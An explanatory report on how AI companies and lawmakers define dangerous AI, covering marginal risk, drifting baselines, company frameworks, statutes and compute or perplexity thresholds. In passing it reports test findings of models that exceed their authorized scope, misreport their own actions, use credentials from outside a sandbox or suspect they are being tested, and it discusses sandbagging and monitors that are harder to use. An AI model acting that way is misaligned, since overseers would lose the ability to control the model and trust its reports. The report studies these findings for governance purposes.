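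So regulators should treat the two cases differently, for example by using expected harm to compare frequent harms and setting a separate limit on the chance of a catastrophe. Without that limit, a large total can distract from the worst outcomes. In the cyber estimate by Anterola and colleagues, most of the $68 billion total comes from a large volume of ordinary crime. Attacks by the most sophisticated groups, including those on critical infrastructure, account for only about $0.25 billion.

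### Added to what?

A model's marginal risk is the difference between the harm with the model and the harm without it. This is sensible to consider, because if a model only repeats instructions that are in every library, blocking those answers inconveniences students and protects hardly anyone. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, considers safety frameworks especially valuable when a model is more than "a similarly effective alternative to existing tools". *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) likewise says that an open model adds little risk if it only copies abilities that are cheap and easy to get elsewhere.

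Marginal risk is also easier to measure than total risk, according to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025). Analysts can often tell that one model is more helpful to criminals than another without knowing how many crimes either will lead to. For cyberattacks, they can use past crimes to estimate what would happen without AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) does this for scenarios such as a ransomware attack on a small company, then estimates what AI would change.

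It matters whether the increase is absolute or relative. As Koessler and colleagues point out, a 5% rise in heart attack deaths means far more deaths than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths. Some risks have no baseline to compare with, so all of the risk is added risk. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) notes that scenarios in which people lose control of AI have no baseline, since they could not happen without AI.

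Choosing the baseline is harder. A company could compare its new model to a world without modern AI, the models available in 2023, its own previous model or a competitor's. Several companies' policies allow them to weaken their safeguards if a competitor has released an equally capable model with weaker ones. The companies reason that criminals will use the competitor's model anyway, so stricter safeguards would not make anyone safer.

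Williams and colleagues doubt that this reasoning usually holds. Criminals might not know about the competitor's model or might have trouble switching to it. They might also get more from two models than from one, as in the attacks that Jones and colleagues tested. The reasoning fails more plainly for accidents. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice to one user in a million, a company with 50 million users will endanger 50 people, however careless its competitors are. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one does is almost 2%.

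Marginal risk can mislead even when every company measures it correctly, as an analogy from Williams and colleagues shows. A man works in five asbestos mines, and exposure in any two of them is enough to give him a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner can truthfully say that the man would have become ill anyway, so by this measure none of them added any risk. In some countries, courts would hold all five liable.

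The same dispute took place on a smaller scale on the forum LessWrong, where the post *marginal risk is bs* argued that with three to ten leading developers, the marginal risk from one should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. A commenter disagreed and proposed a case with three developers and an independent 80% chance for each. If that is each developer's chance of causing a catastrophe, the total chance is 99.2%. Without one of them it would be 96%, so that developer adds only 3.2 percentage points, about a thirtieth of the total. The commenter's arithmetic is right, but it also supports the post's complaint, because each developer seems to add less risk when the others make catastrophe more likely.

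### How the baseline drifts

Comparing each model with the previous one creates another problem. Suppose, as before, that the expected harm from cyberattacks without AI is $200 million a year, and that each of ten releases raises that harm by 10% over the previous release.

| Release | Expected harm a year | Added since the last release | Added since before AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $200 million | – | – |
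| 1st | $220 million | $20 million | $20 million |
| 4th | $293 million | $27 million | $93 million |
| 5th | $322 million | $29 million | $122 million |
| 10th | $519 million | $47 million | $319 million |

After ten releases, the harm has grown by a factor of 1.1^10, or about 2.6. If the regulator allows each release to add no more than $100 million in harm compared with the one before, all ten pass easily. Compared with the baseline without AI, the fifth release already exceeds the limit. Whether a model counts as dangerous therefore depends on the comparison, and if the regulator compares each release only with the previous one, danger can build up without any release counting as dangerous.

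In 2026, Ziosi and colleagues found that developers use a mixture of baselines, some of which shift over time, and warned that total risk could rise across the industry without anyone noticing. More established safety-critical industries usually judge a system against a limit fixed in advance. An earlier workshop paper, *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, found that developers' policies did not consistently state which baseline they used.

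Open-weight models make the drift harder to reverse because, as *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out, nobody can recall them. If a company releases an open model because a closed one is equally dangerous, and the closed one is later withdrawn, the open one still poses the danger. A comparison made at release can also become outdated once users retrain the model, so *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* proposes specifying in advance which changes should lead to a new evaluation.

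A moving baseline does not have to let each new system be riskier than the last. Ziosi and colleagues mention a principle in European transport that a new system must be no more dangerous than the best existing ones. All ten releases in the table would fail this rule because it allows no increase in risk. But the rule suits trains better than AI models. A new train usually replaces an old one, while people may go on using older AI models alongside a new one, so total risk can grow even if the new model is no riskier than the old ones.

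The other solution is to keep the baseline fixed, as Anterola and colleagues do in their measure of AI research. If they updated the trend every year, steady acceleration would raise it, and a model might never exceed it by a factor of five. For misuse, the natural fixed baseline is a world without modern AI. This will become harder to estimate, because criminals, police and software companies all now use AI and nobody can observe what they would have done without it. Using the level of risk in a particular year, such as 2023, as the baseline would at least allow it to be based on records.

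A fixed baseline also does not show what a single decision would change. If nine models in the table are already available and will stay available, withholding the tenth prevents $47 million of harm a year, not $319 million. A regulator needs the first figure to judge what the release would add and the second to judge whether the total is still tolerable.

When the total reaches its limit, someone has to decide which companies must hold back. The company behind the fifth release may object that it adds only $29 million, while the previous four releases have used up $93 million of the $100 million allowed. A regulator could give each company a share of the limit, or require the earlier companies to improve their safeguards to make room, but no company can impose either arrangement on its competitors.

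## The thresholds that AI companies set

Many leading AI developers have set limits for themselves by publishing safety frameworks built on if-then commitments. If a model reaches a specified capability, the company must have specified safeguards in place before it continues training the model or releases it. For example, a company might promise that once a model can break into a well-defended network without help, the company will store the model's parameters where criminals cannot steal them, and will sell access only after its filters stop most attempts at misuse. Such a promise is easier to make before the company has a finished product and customers waiting for it.

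METR introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company policy followed that September, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The idea became a shared public commitment in May 2024, when 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each company promised to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

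The Seoul wording concerns residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards, and its use of "intolerable" resembles Guide 51's idea of tolerable risk. But each company could decide for itself which risks were intolerable, and most defined their thresholds in terms of capabilities.

### Twelve policies compared

By December 2025, 20 companies had signed and 12 had published a framework. METR counted how many of the 12 frameworks contained each of nine elements.

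| Element | Frameworks that have it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 |
| Arrangements for oversight | 12 |
| A procedure for updating the framework | 12 |
| Protection of model parameters against theft | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting release | 9 |
| Timing of tests | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests designed to draw out a model's full abilities | 7 |

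Every company says how it may change its framework, but only eight say when they would stop developing a model. The last row matters because a company that makes little effort to draw out a model's abilities may never notice that the model has crossed a threshold.

METR also lists the threats that each framework covers. Eleven of the 12 mention biological or chemical weapons and 11 mention hacking or malware, but only six mention automated AI research. Only Google DeepMind and NVIDIA include persuasion or manipulation.

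These counts record whether an element is present, not how well it works. Microsoft has capability levels, but its lowest level for weapons mixes capability with propensity, because a model can fall into it simply by not answering questions about attacks. A knowledgeable model that refuses to help would qualify until somebody found a way around its refusals.

### How the wording differs

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability thresholds for each kind of danger it tracks. A model that reaches the "High" threshold could significantly increase existing risks of severe harm, so OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model that reaches the "Critical" threshold could create a new kind of threat, so OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, even if it has no plans to release the model.

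Google DeepMind traces the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, then sets each "Critical Capability Level" at the minimum abilities a model would need to cause such harm. Meta asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" one of the scenarios that the company thinks could be enough to cause a catastrophe. If so, and if safeguards cannot reduce the risk, Meta says it will stop development.

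Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective 8 July, sets out thresholds in a table. One column describes what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do, and another describes what it thinks the whole industry should do.

The differences are easiest to see in the thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. The entries for Google DeepMind and Meta use the wording that METR compared in December 2025.

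| Threshold | What the model could do | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Give people with basic relevant training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI, Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the engineering itself when connected to equipment | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | Help people with low to medium resources in ways that add expected harm "at severe scale" | A world without generative AI |
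| Anthropic, known weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain weapons and use them | Not stated |
| Anthropic, new weapons | Replace the world-leading specialist whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit | For example, the best AI models of 2023 |
| Meta, critical | Uniquely enable a scenario such as a small, unskilled group carrying out complex laboratory work | Other available means, by implication |

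Only Google DeepMind's threshold refers to expected harm, so an assessor who took it literally would have to estimate what attackers would do as well as what the model can do. OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds refer to help given to a particular kind of person, which a company can test more directly with an uplift trial. The baselines from 2021 and 2023 stay fixed, which keeps each new model from looking harmless beside the last one. Meta's implied baseline rises as other models improve, so it becomes harder for any new model to enable something that nothing else can.

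OpenAI also has criteria for deciding which dangers to track. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* lists five: the danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. OpenAI decided that capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement meet all five.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists several other dangers only as subjects for research, including nuclear and radiological threats, a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own, and sandbagging. OpenAI deals with persuasion outside the framework, partly by restricting the use of its products in political campaigns. An extremely persuasive model could therefore cross a threshold at Google DeepMind but not at OpenAI, which has no threshold for persuasion.

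The criteria keep the list short enough to manage, but they require a danger to be measurable. A danger that nobody knows how to measure therefore gets no threshold, although that uncertainty might be a reason for more caution. Sandbagging is a good example because a model that deliberately did badly on tests would make the measurements in every other category less reliable. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* similarly objects that the framework covers only specific, named and measurable things that might go wrong.

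### Three verdicts on a hacking model

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes two ways a model can reach the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. One is to find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and write working exploits for them without human intervention. The other is to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal. Both concern what the model can do, so whether it reaches the threshold doesn't depend on what competitors have released.

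Under Meta's wording, whether a model crosses the threshold depends on what attackers can already do without it. Suppose two companies finish models with identical hacking skills, one in March and the other in June, and those skills are enough to shut down a country's payment system. In March nothing else could enable the attack, so the first model crosses Meta's threshold. If criminals get hold of that model in April, the June model does not cross the threshold, because it enables nothing that they cannot already do. Both models would cross OpenAI's threshold. It is also unclear whether a rival's model counts as an alternative under Meta's wording if only vetted customers can use it.

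The outcome-based threshold can also be stricter. A model that cannot find new security flaws might still be able to hold convincing phone conversations with a million bank customers at once. If Meta had listed fraud on that scale as a route to catastrophe, and no other tool could carry it out, the model would cross Meta's threshold. It would probably not meet OpenAI's definition of Critical, which covers exploits and attacks on well-protected systems.

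A capability threshold is easier to test than an outcome threshold, and it requires a company to protect its model even when rivals are careless. An outcome threshold avoids restrictions that would prevent no harm. But to apply one, a company has to know more about attackers, defences and other companies' models than it usually does.

Anthropic's current policy, the July 2026 version, sets no threshold for hacking skill. The 2025 version listed cyber operations as an area of concern but left undecided what level of skill would require stronger safeguards, and the February 2026 rewrite dropped the category. One possible reason is that the policy covers only the most severe harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". The extra cybercrime that Anterola and colleagues expect from public access to a model like Claude Mythos Preview would be enormous,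 but it arguably would not destabilize global systems.

Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview in April because of its hacking skills, even though no threshold in the policy required it to.

### A Critical model goes on sale

OpenAI's Critical threshold had its first real test on 7 August 2026, when the company announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. As with biology in 2025, this uncertainty was enough for OpenAI to adopt stricter precautions. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security requirements and began monitoring the model for risky actions whenever it worked as an agent.

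OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes further measures the company took in response to the Hugging Face break-in. It stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold. The new monitoring system used roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitored. If the system raised its most urgent kind of alert, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

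On 1 September OpenAI went beyond "cannot rule out" and stated in *Path to Astra* that Astra was the first model to meet the Critical threshold. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reported that, during expert-led tests, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a browser and in the core of an operating system, and had built working exploits. On 3 September OpenAI released the model to a limited set of organizations as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* promised access to all paying ChatGPT users over the following days.

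OpenAI could therefore sell a model with "Critical" capability. The model's capability determined how much protection it needed, and OpenAI then decided whether to release it by judging the risk that remained after those protections. OpenAI made that judgment less than four weeks after the first warning.

The 2025 framework gave little guidance on what those protections should be. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique of that version, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet specified its responses to Critical thresholds. The company had defined the threshold in advance but had to work out much of its response after a model seemed to have crossed it.

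It is also hard to tell how well the protections work. Some of OpenAI's monitors read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. InfoQ noted that, according to the system card for GPT-6 Astra, this reasoning had become substantially harder to monitor in Astra, which was also the first model to need protection at the Critical level. Other monitors examine the model's internal activity and actions, so the system doesn't depend entirely on written reasoning.

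### A shelved model and a paused release

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to Astra, on safety grounds (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one testing whether it stayed within the scope of what it was authorized to do and the other whether it properly reported its actions.

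In this case, "dangerous" referred to a model's propensity to exceed its authorized limits. GPT-6 Astra had Critical hacking skills, but it went beyond its authorized target in 0% of cases in a test based on the Hugging Face incident. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 48% of cases when tested without the public product's safeguards. OpenAI sold Astra but shelved a successor that was more likely to exceed its limits.

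None of the three categories in the *Preparedness Framework* measures this tendency directly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) likewise covers alignment and preparedness in separate chapters. An outsider who knew only the thresholds could not have predicted that OpenAI would release the first model and shelve the second.

Anthropic's decision in November to pause releases was about residual risk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that, along with delaying its next training run, Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Once they did, the company could presumably sell the same models without making them less capable. This is close to the original if-then form, in which a company waits if a capability exists but the safeguards are not ready.

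The same month, Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Claude Mythos 5.2 as low. The rating concerns what the model might do on its own, while the pause concerns what users might do with such models, so the two don't conflict. A model with this rating can still have dangerous skills. Help Net Security reported the release in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

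The rating is a judgment about residual risk that relies heavily on evidence of propensity. In a deliberately weakened test environment, Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the environment in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. This is a large improvement, but the model may have known it was being watched. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in 96% of cases a pre-release version considered whether it was in an alignment test.

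A low rating can also go out of date without any change to the model. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems depends partly on how heavily people rely on a system and how much access it has to sensitive assets. A model could therefore cross the threshold if a company moved it from drafting emails to managing the training of its successors.

On 24 November Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely, and that internal tests had found those models hard to contain or control. This worry combines all three meanings of "dangerous": the models are very capable, they tend to get around restrictions, and current safeguards would leave too much risk.

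Employees disagreed about what to do, and their answers imply different ideas of the danger. Those who think the problem is fixable are worried about residual risk, which better safeguards could reduce. Those who want training to stop seem to regard the models' capabilities or tendencies as too dangerous to manage. Some staff have discussed keeping future models for internal use, which would protect the public from misuse. But Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and the Hugging Face break-in began with an internal test. The Axios report is evidence that insiders disagree, but it contains no measurements that outsiders could use to judge who is right.

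### Companies that revise their own limits

The main criticism of company frameworks is that the same company sets the limit, tests the model against it, decides whether the model passes and can change the limit afterwards. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, the journalist Jasper Jackson (2026) credits OpenAI for shelving the model but argues that a private company should not be responsible for such a decision.

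Outsiders have limited influence over these decisions. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which oversees the framework and recommends safeguards, is made up of the company's own leaders. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team still exists.

Anthropic's chief executive and another senior official decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must approve the assessment if Anthropic's case relies heavily on the risk that competitors pose regardless of what Anthropic does. Anthropic must obtain an outside review only if the trust asks for one, or if a model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version of the assessment leaves out important information. About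 once a year, a third party checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy in less than three years, five of them in 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. The most important change came in the 2026 rewrite, which turned the most demanding safeguards into recommendations for the industry that Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone.

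The company now promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It also promises a delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, and its own are not yet as good. Neither promise applies if competitors are close behind and at least one of them lacks strong safety measures. Leading companies are only a few months apart, so this may well be when a promise would matter most.

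Anthropic's reason is that a careful company that stops while others continue may leave the world less safe, because the least careful developers then set the pace. The small estimated effect of Anthropic's own training delay supports part of this argument. The policy also lets Anthropic pause when it doesn't have to, as it did in November, but outsiders can't count on it to do so again because such pauses are voluntary.

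The timing of a smaller revision also raises concern. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its stricter security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, and later that month the company began applying the standard to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic explained that the standard was meant to stop large numbers of people from using an unprotected model, and that a jailbreak was more likely to allow this than theft by one of the few employees capable of it. The explanation is plausible, but it would have been more convincing a year earlier, when the company did not yet have to meet the standard.

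### When a fixed limit stops making sense

Companies reply that fixed limits go out of date, and they have good examples. One of Anthropic's early tests of autonomy used tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, and the best models can now finish much longer ones. If passing that test still triggered the strictest safeguards, the safeguards would apply to nearly every leading model, and the test would not show which models needed special care. Anthropic had already concluded in 2024 that the abilities it was testing for did not require its stricter standard.

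Anthropic now considers a specific list of controls for future models "overly rigid" because safeguards also change, and a better filter might replace three older controls.

Some thresholds were also unclear from the start. Anthropic's policy has one for automated AI research. A model can cross it by becoming able to replace all of the company's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost. The company will also treat it as crossed if AI progress reaches twice its earlier pace and automation is plausibly a major cause. Anthropic revised this part of the policy in April and again in July.

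Anthropic illustrates the doubling with a year in which developers use three times as much computing and their algorithms become three times as efficient, a ninefold gain overall. Doubling that rate would fit two such years of progress into one, an 81-fold gain. If progress without AI tools would have slowed to threefold a year, and the tools kept it at ninefold, AI would be doubling the rate of progress compared with what people could achieve alone. But under the July revision, the model would not have crossed the threshold, because the overall pace would not have increased.

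Anthropic argues that such a trend may simply continue, and that the threshold is meant to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement. That is reasonable for an outcome-based threshold. But a model that contributed half of all AI progress would have an extraordinary capability, and the company could cite a slowdown elsewhere as a reason not to count the model as crossing the threshold.

The reply that limits become outdated is therefore convincing for tests and lists of controls, but much less so for the amount of risk a company will accept. American aviation regulators can keep their limit on catastrophic failures while engineers change their tests and aircraft. An AI company could likewise keep its promise to stop at a certain level of risk while revising how it measures that risk. Anthropic weakened its promise because of competition, not because the old limit had become technically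 obsolete.

Timing helps to distinguish a necessary correction from a convenient one. A company has less to gain from changing a threshold when its models are nowhere near it than just before a release. In August 2026, soon after Astra came close to the highest threshold, OpenAI announced that it would revise its framework. The measures it announced at the time were stricter than before, which counts against the explanation that it wanted to loosen its own limits. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, still used the High and Critical categories.

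Both companies are now moving from fixed requirements towards structured arguments that a model is safe enough. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for such an argument before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Anthropic wants developers to make a "strong argument" that they have contained each danger. This suits a technology that changes every few months, but it makes broken promises harder to identify, because outsiders have to agree on what counts as a strong argument before they can check whether a company has made one. They could more easily check a fixed requirement, such as a promise to keep a model off the market once it can break into a certain kind of network.

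Anthropic acknowledges that one company's idea of good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's. Its policy says the best solution is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and decide which must make a case for safety and whether that case is good enough.

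## How laws define dangerous AI

When a legislature defines dangerous AI, companies can't revise the definition shortly before a release. The definition also determines which models the law covers. Lawmakers in Washington, Brussels, California and New York have written definitions that variously describe a hazard, a risk or an amount of harm.

### The definitions

President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one that is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters and works in a wide range of contexts. The model must also perform very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it does. The order's examples were making it substantially easier for non-experts to produce or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and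 exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception.

The order used the word "risk" but defined a hazard. It covered models based on what they could do, even if the developer sold them with safeguards against unsafe use. Shevlane and colleagues had proposed much the same approach a few months earlier. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the newer Executive Order 14409 creates a category of "covered frontier models", but government oversight of them is voluntary and does not include licensing.

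The EU's AI Act uses the term "systemic risk", which it defines as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society, and it must be able to spread at scale. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) quotes the full definition.

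This definition is closer to risk in the Guide 51 sense because reach is a form of exposure. According to a recital in the Act, the risk grows with a model's capabilities and reach, and also depends on factors such as its access to tools and how the developer releases it. But the Act specifies no probability or minimum amount of harm. Read literally, the definition doesn't require an impact that comes from reach to be harmful. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the standard rises whenever the best models improve.

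Uuk and colleagues reviewed 86 papers and found 13 kinds of systemic risk, including environmental damage, concentration of power and harm to animals. The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act, names only four:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

Companies that follow the code must still look for others. Apart from manipulation, the list closely matches the three examples in Biden's order.

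California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) defines "catastrophic risk" as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident, according to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill. The model must also have done at least one of several listed things, which Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) summarizes as helping to create or release weapons of the kinds above, carrying out cyberattacks or serious crimes without "meaningful human oversight", and evading the developer's control.

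SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by a minimum severity rather than by expected harm. A 1 in 100 chance of $2 billion in damage could count as catastrophic, while a certain loss of $900 million would not, even though its expected harm is 45 times as large.

The law also includes a test of marginal risk. According to Goodwin, it excludes dangers from publicly accessible information. The information must be available from a source other than a foundation model, such as a library book. A company therefore can't claim the exclusion by pointing to a rival's chatbot, and the baseline doesn't change as AI models improve.

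New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition of catastrophic risk and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to enforce the act, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

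### One model under every definition

Suppose a company trains a model with 200 billion parameters on 50 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per parameter for each token, so the training takes about

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^25 operations.

The finished model can break into an ordinary company's network by itself. Anyone can buy access to it, though filters block most misuse. Analysts expect criminals to get past the filters and use the model in 3,000 attacks a year, averaging $500,000 of damage each, for a total of $1.5 billion a year. They also estimate a 1 in 500 chance each year of a single attack that does $2 billion of damage, which adds $4 million a year of expected harm.

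| Legal text | What it defines | Does this model count? |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | A hazard | Yes, and the filters make no difference |
| EU AI Act | A risk that comes from advanced capabilities | Yes, unless the company can rebut the presumption |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | A risk of a minimum amount of harm | No, because training took fewer than 10^26 operations |

If the company had used four times as many operations, the state laws would cover the model. The 3,000 ordinary attacks still wouldn't make the risk catastrophic, because none of them would come near $1 billion. The classification would depend on whether a 1 in 500 chance is "material", a term the statute doesn't define numerically. If a criminal directed the huge attack step by step, it might not count either, because a human would have overseen it. The definition could then exclude more than 99% of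 the expected harm.

Uuk and colleagues found that systemic risks tend to build up and rarely have a single source, so a rule about single incidents will miss many of them. Such a rule is much easier to apply, though. It is hard to count the people harmed by a gradual loss of trust in the news, whereas after an explosion at a chemical plant, investigators can count the injured and investigate whether an AI model contributed.

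### Why laws count operations

Testing every AI model for dangerous capabilities would take too long, so lawmakers use training compute to decide which ones need attention. The EU's law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Biden's order used a threshold of 10^26 operations to decide which companies had to report to the government, and the American state laws use the same threshold to define a "frontier model".

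A developer can calculate a model's training compute before training begins, and two engineers would get roughly the same answer, which is rarely true of a capability test. Training compute also predicted hazardous knowledge quite well in the study by Ren and colleagues. A high threshold exempts universities and small companies because they can't afford such large training runs.

But compute is a measure of what went into a model, so it misses several sources of danger:

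- A small model can be hazardous in a narrow field. Biden's order allowed for this with a limit a thousand times lower, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences.
- Better tools can make a model more dangerous without any more training, as Google's did for GPT-4 Turbo.
- A weak model can do great harm if people rely on it for important work, like the one that fills in drug orders at a hospital.

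The most serious problem is that developers keep learning to do more with the same number of operations. Kaplan disclosed in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations, and a backslashN post quotes him as saying that many used "considerably less". According to the post, the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after the first stage. SB 53 also counts those stages, so the figure can be compared with the law's threshold, and most of the year's Claude models are not frontier models under California law.

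Anthropic is probably still covered by the law. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* defines a "frontier developer" as a company that has trained, or begun to train, at least one model using more than 10^26 operations, and a "large" one as a frontier developer whose yearly revenue also exceeds $500 million. A commenter on backslashN's post thinks the Mythos and Fable models may well have used more than 10^26 operations. But the law's definition of catastrophic risk covers only frontier models. If Anthropic trained a model with strong hacking skills using 5 × 10^25 operations, that model would fall outside the definition, however much harm it was likely to cause.

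California could copy the EU's number. At the sixfold yearly gain in efficiency that Ho and colleagues estimated, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^25 after

ln 10 / ln 6 ≈ 1.3 years,

so the lower threshold would gain the state about 15 months. Cutting the threshold sixfold every year would keep up with progress, but after five years it would be about 1.3 × 10^22. That is less than a twentieth of what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. The law would then cover a great many universities and small firms. If the estimate of efficiency is right, some of their models would be as capable as today's best, and a regulator would have to inspect hundreds of developers instead of a handful.

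SB 53 does at least allow its definitions to be revised. Under the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, the Department of Technology recommends in a yearly report whether to update them, with the first report due by 1 January 2027. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) also announced next steps towards mandatory standards.

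### Pretraining loss as a limit

One proposed replacement for compute is pretraining loss, the measure behind OpenAI's idea of common limits. For a text of *n* tokens, it is

L = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ),

where each *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss means better predictions. Researchers also call this quantity log-perplexity, and perplexity itself is e^L. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

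In November, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that companies should compare their models by perplexity and use it to set shared safety standards. Pachocki reasons that modern AI gets most of its intelligence from learning to compress a very large body of data, which is mathematically equivalent to predicting it. Unlike compute, perplexity would reflect improvements in algorithms. It would also remain useful if AI systems took over most of the research.

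OpenAI tested 13 of its models on a fixed set of code that it had kept out of their training, and published the results. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that.

*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki as expecting "further transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.7, though he admits he doesn't know what they will be. Assuming natural logarithms, as is usual, a model at 0.7 assigns the right token a typical probability of 49.7%, compared with 50.7% at 0.68. Going from 0.7 to 0.68 would have taken about 11 months at the old rate and takes about seven weeks at the new one, so a legal limit would have to be very precise to be useful.

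Different companies' numbers are also hard to compare. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic divides words into more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. If two models predict words equally well, with a loss of 1.2 per word, one that uses 1.2 tokens per word has a loss of 1.0 per token, while one that uses 1.6 has a loss of 0.75 and would look much closer to a limit. Measuring loss per character would solve this, but companies would still have to test their models on the same text and keep that text out of their training data.

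Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool, such as for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, describes them with his figures.

He first objects that loss leaves out everything a model learns in reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of general capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) adds that three successive Claude Sonnet models had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. The testers did not use the same settings for every model, so small differences mean little, but a gap of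 12 or 15 points is large.

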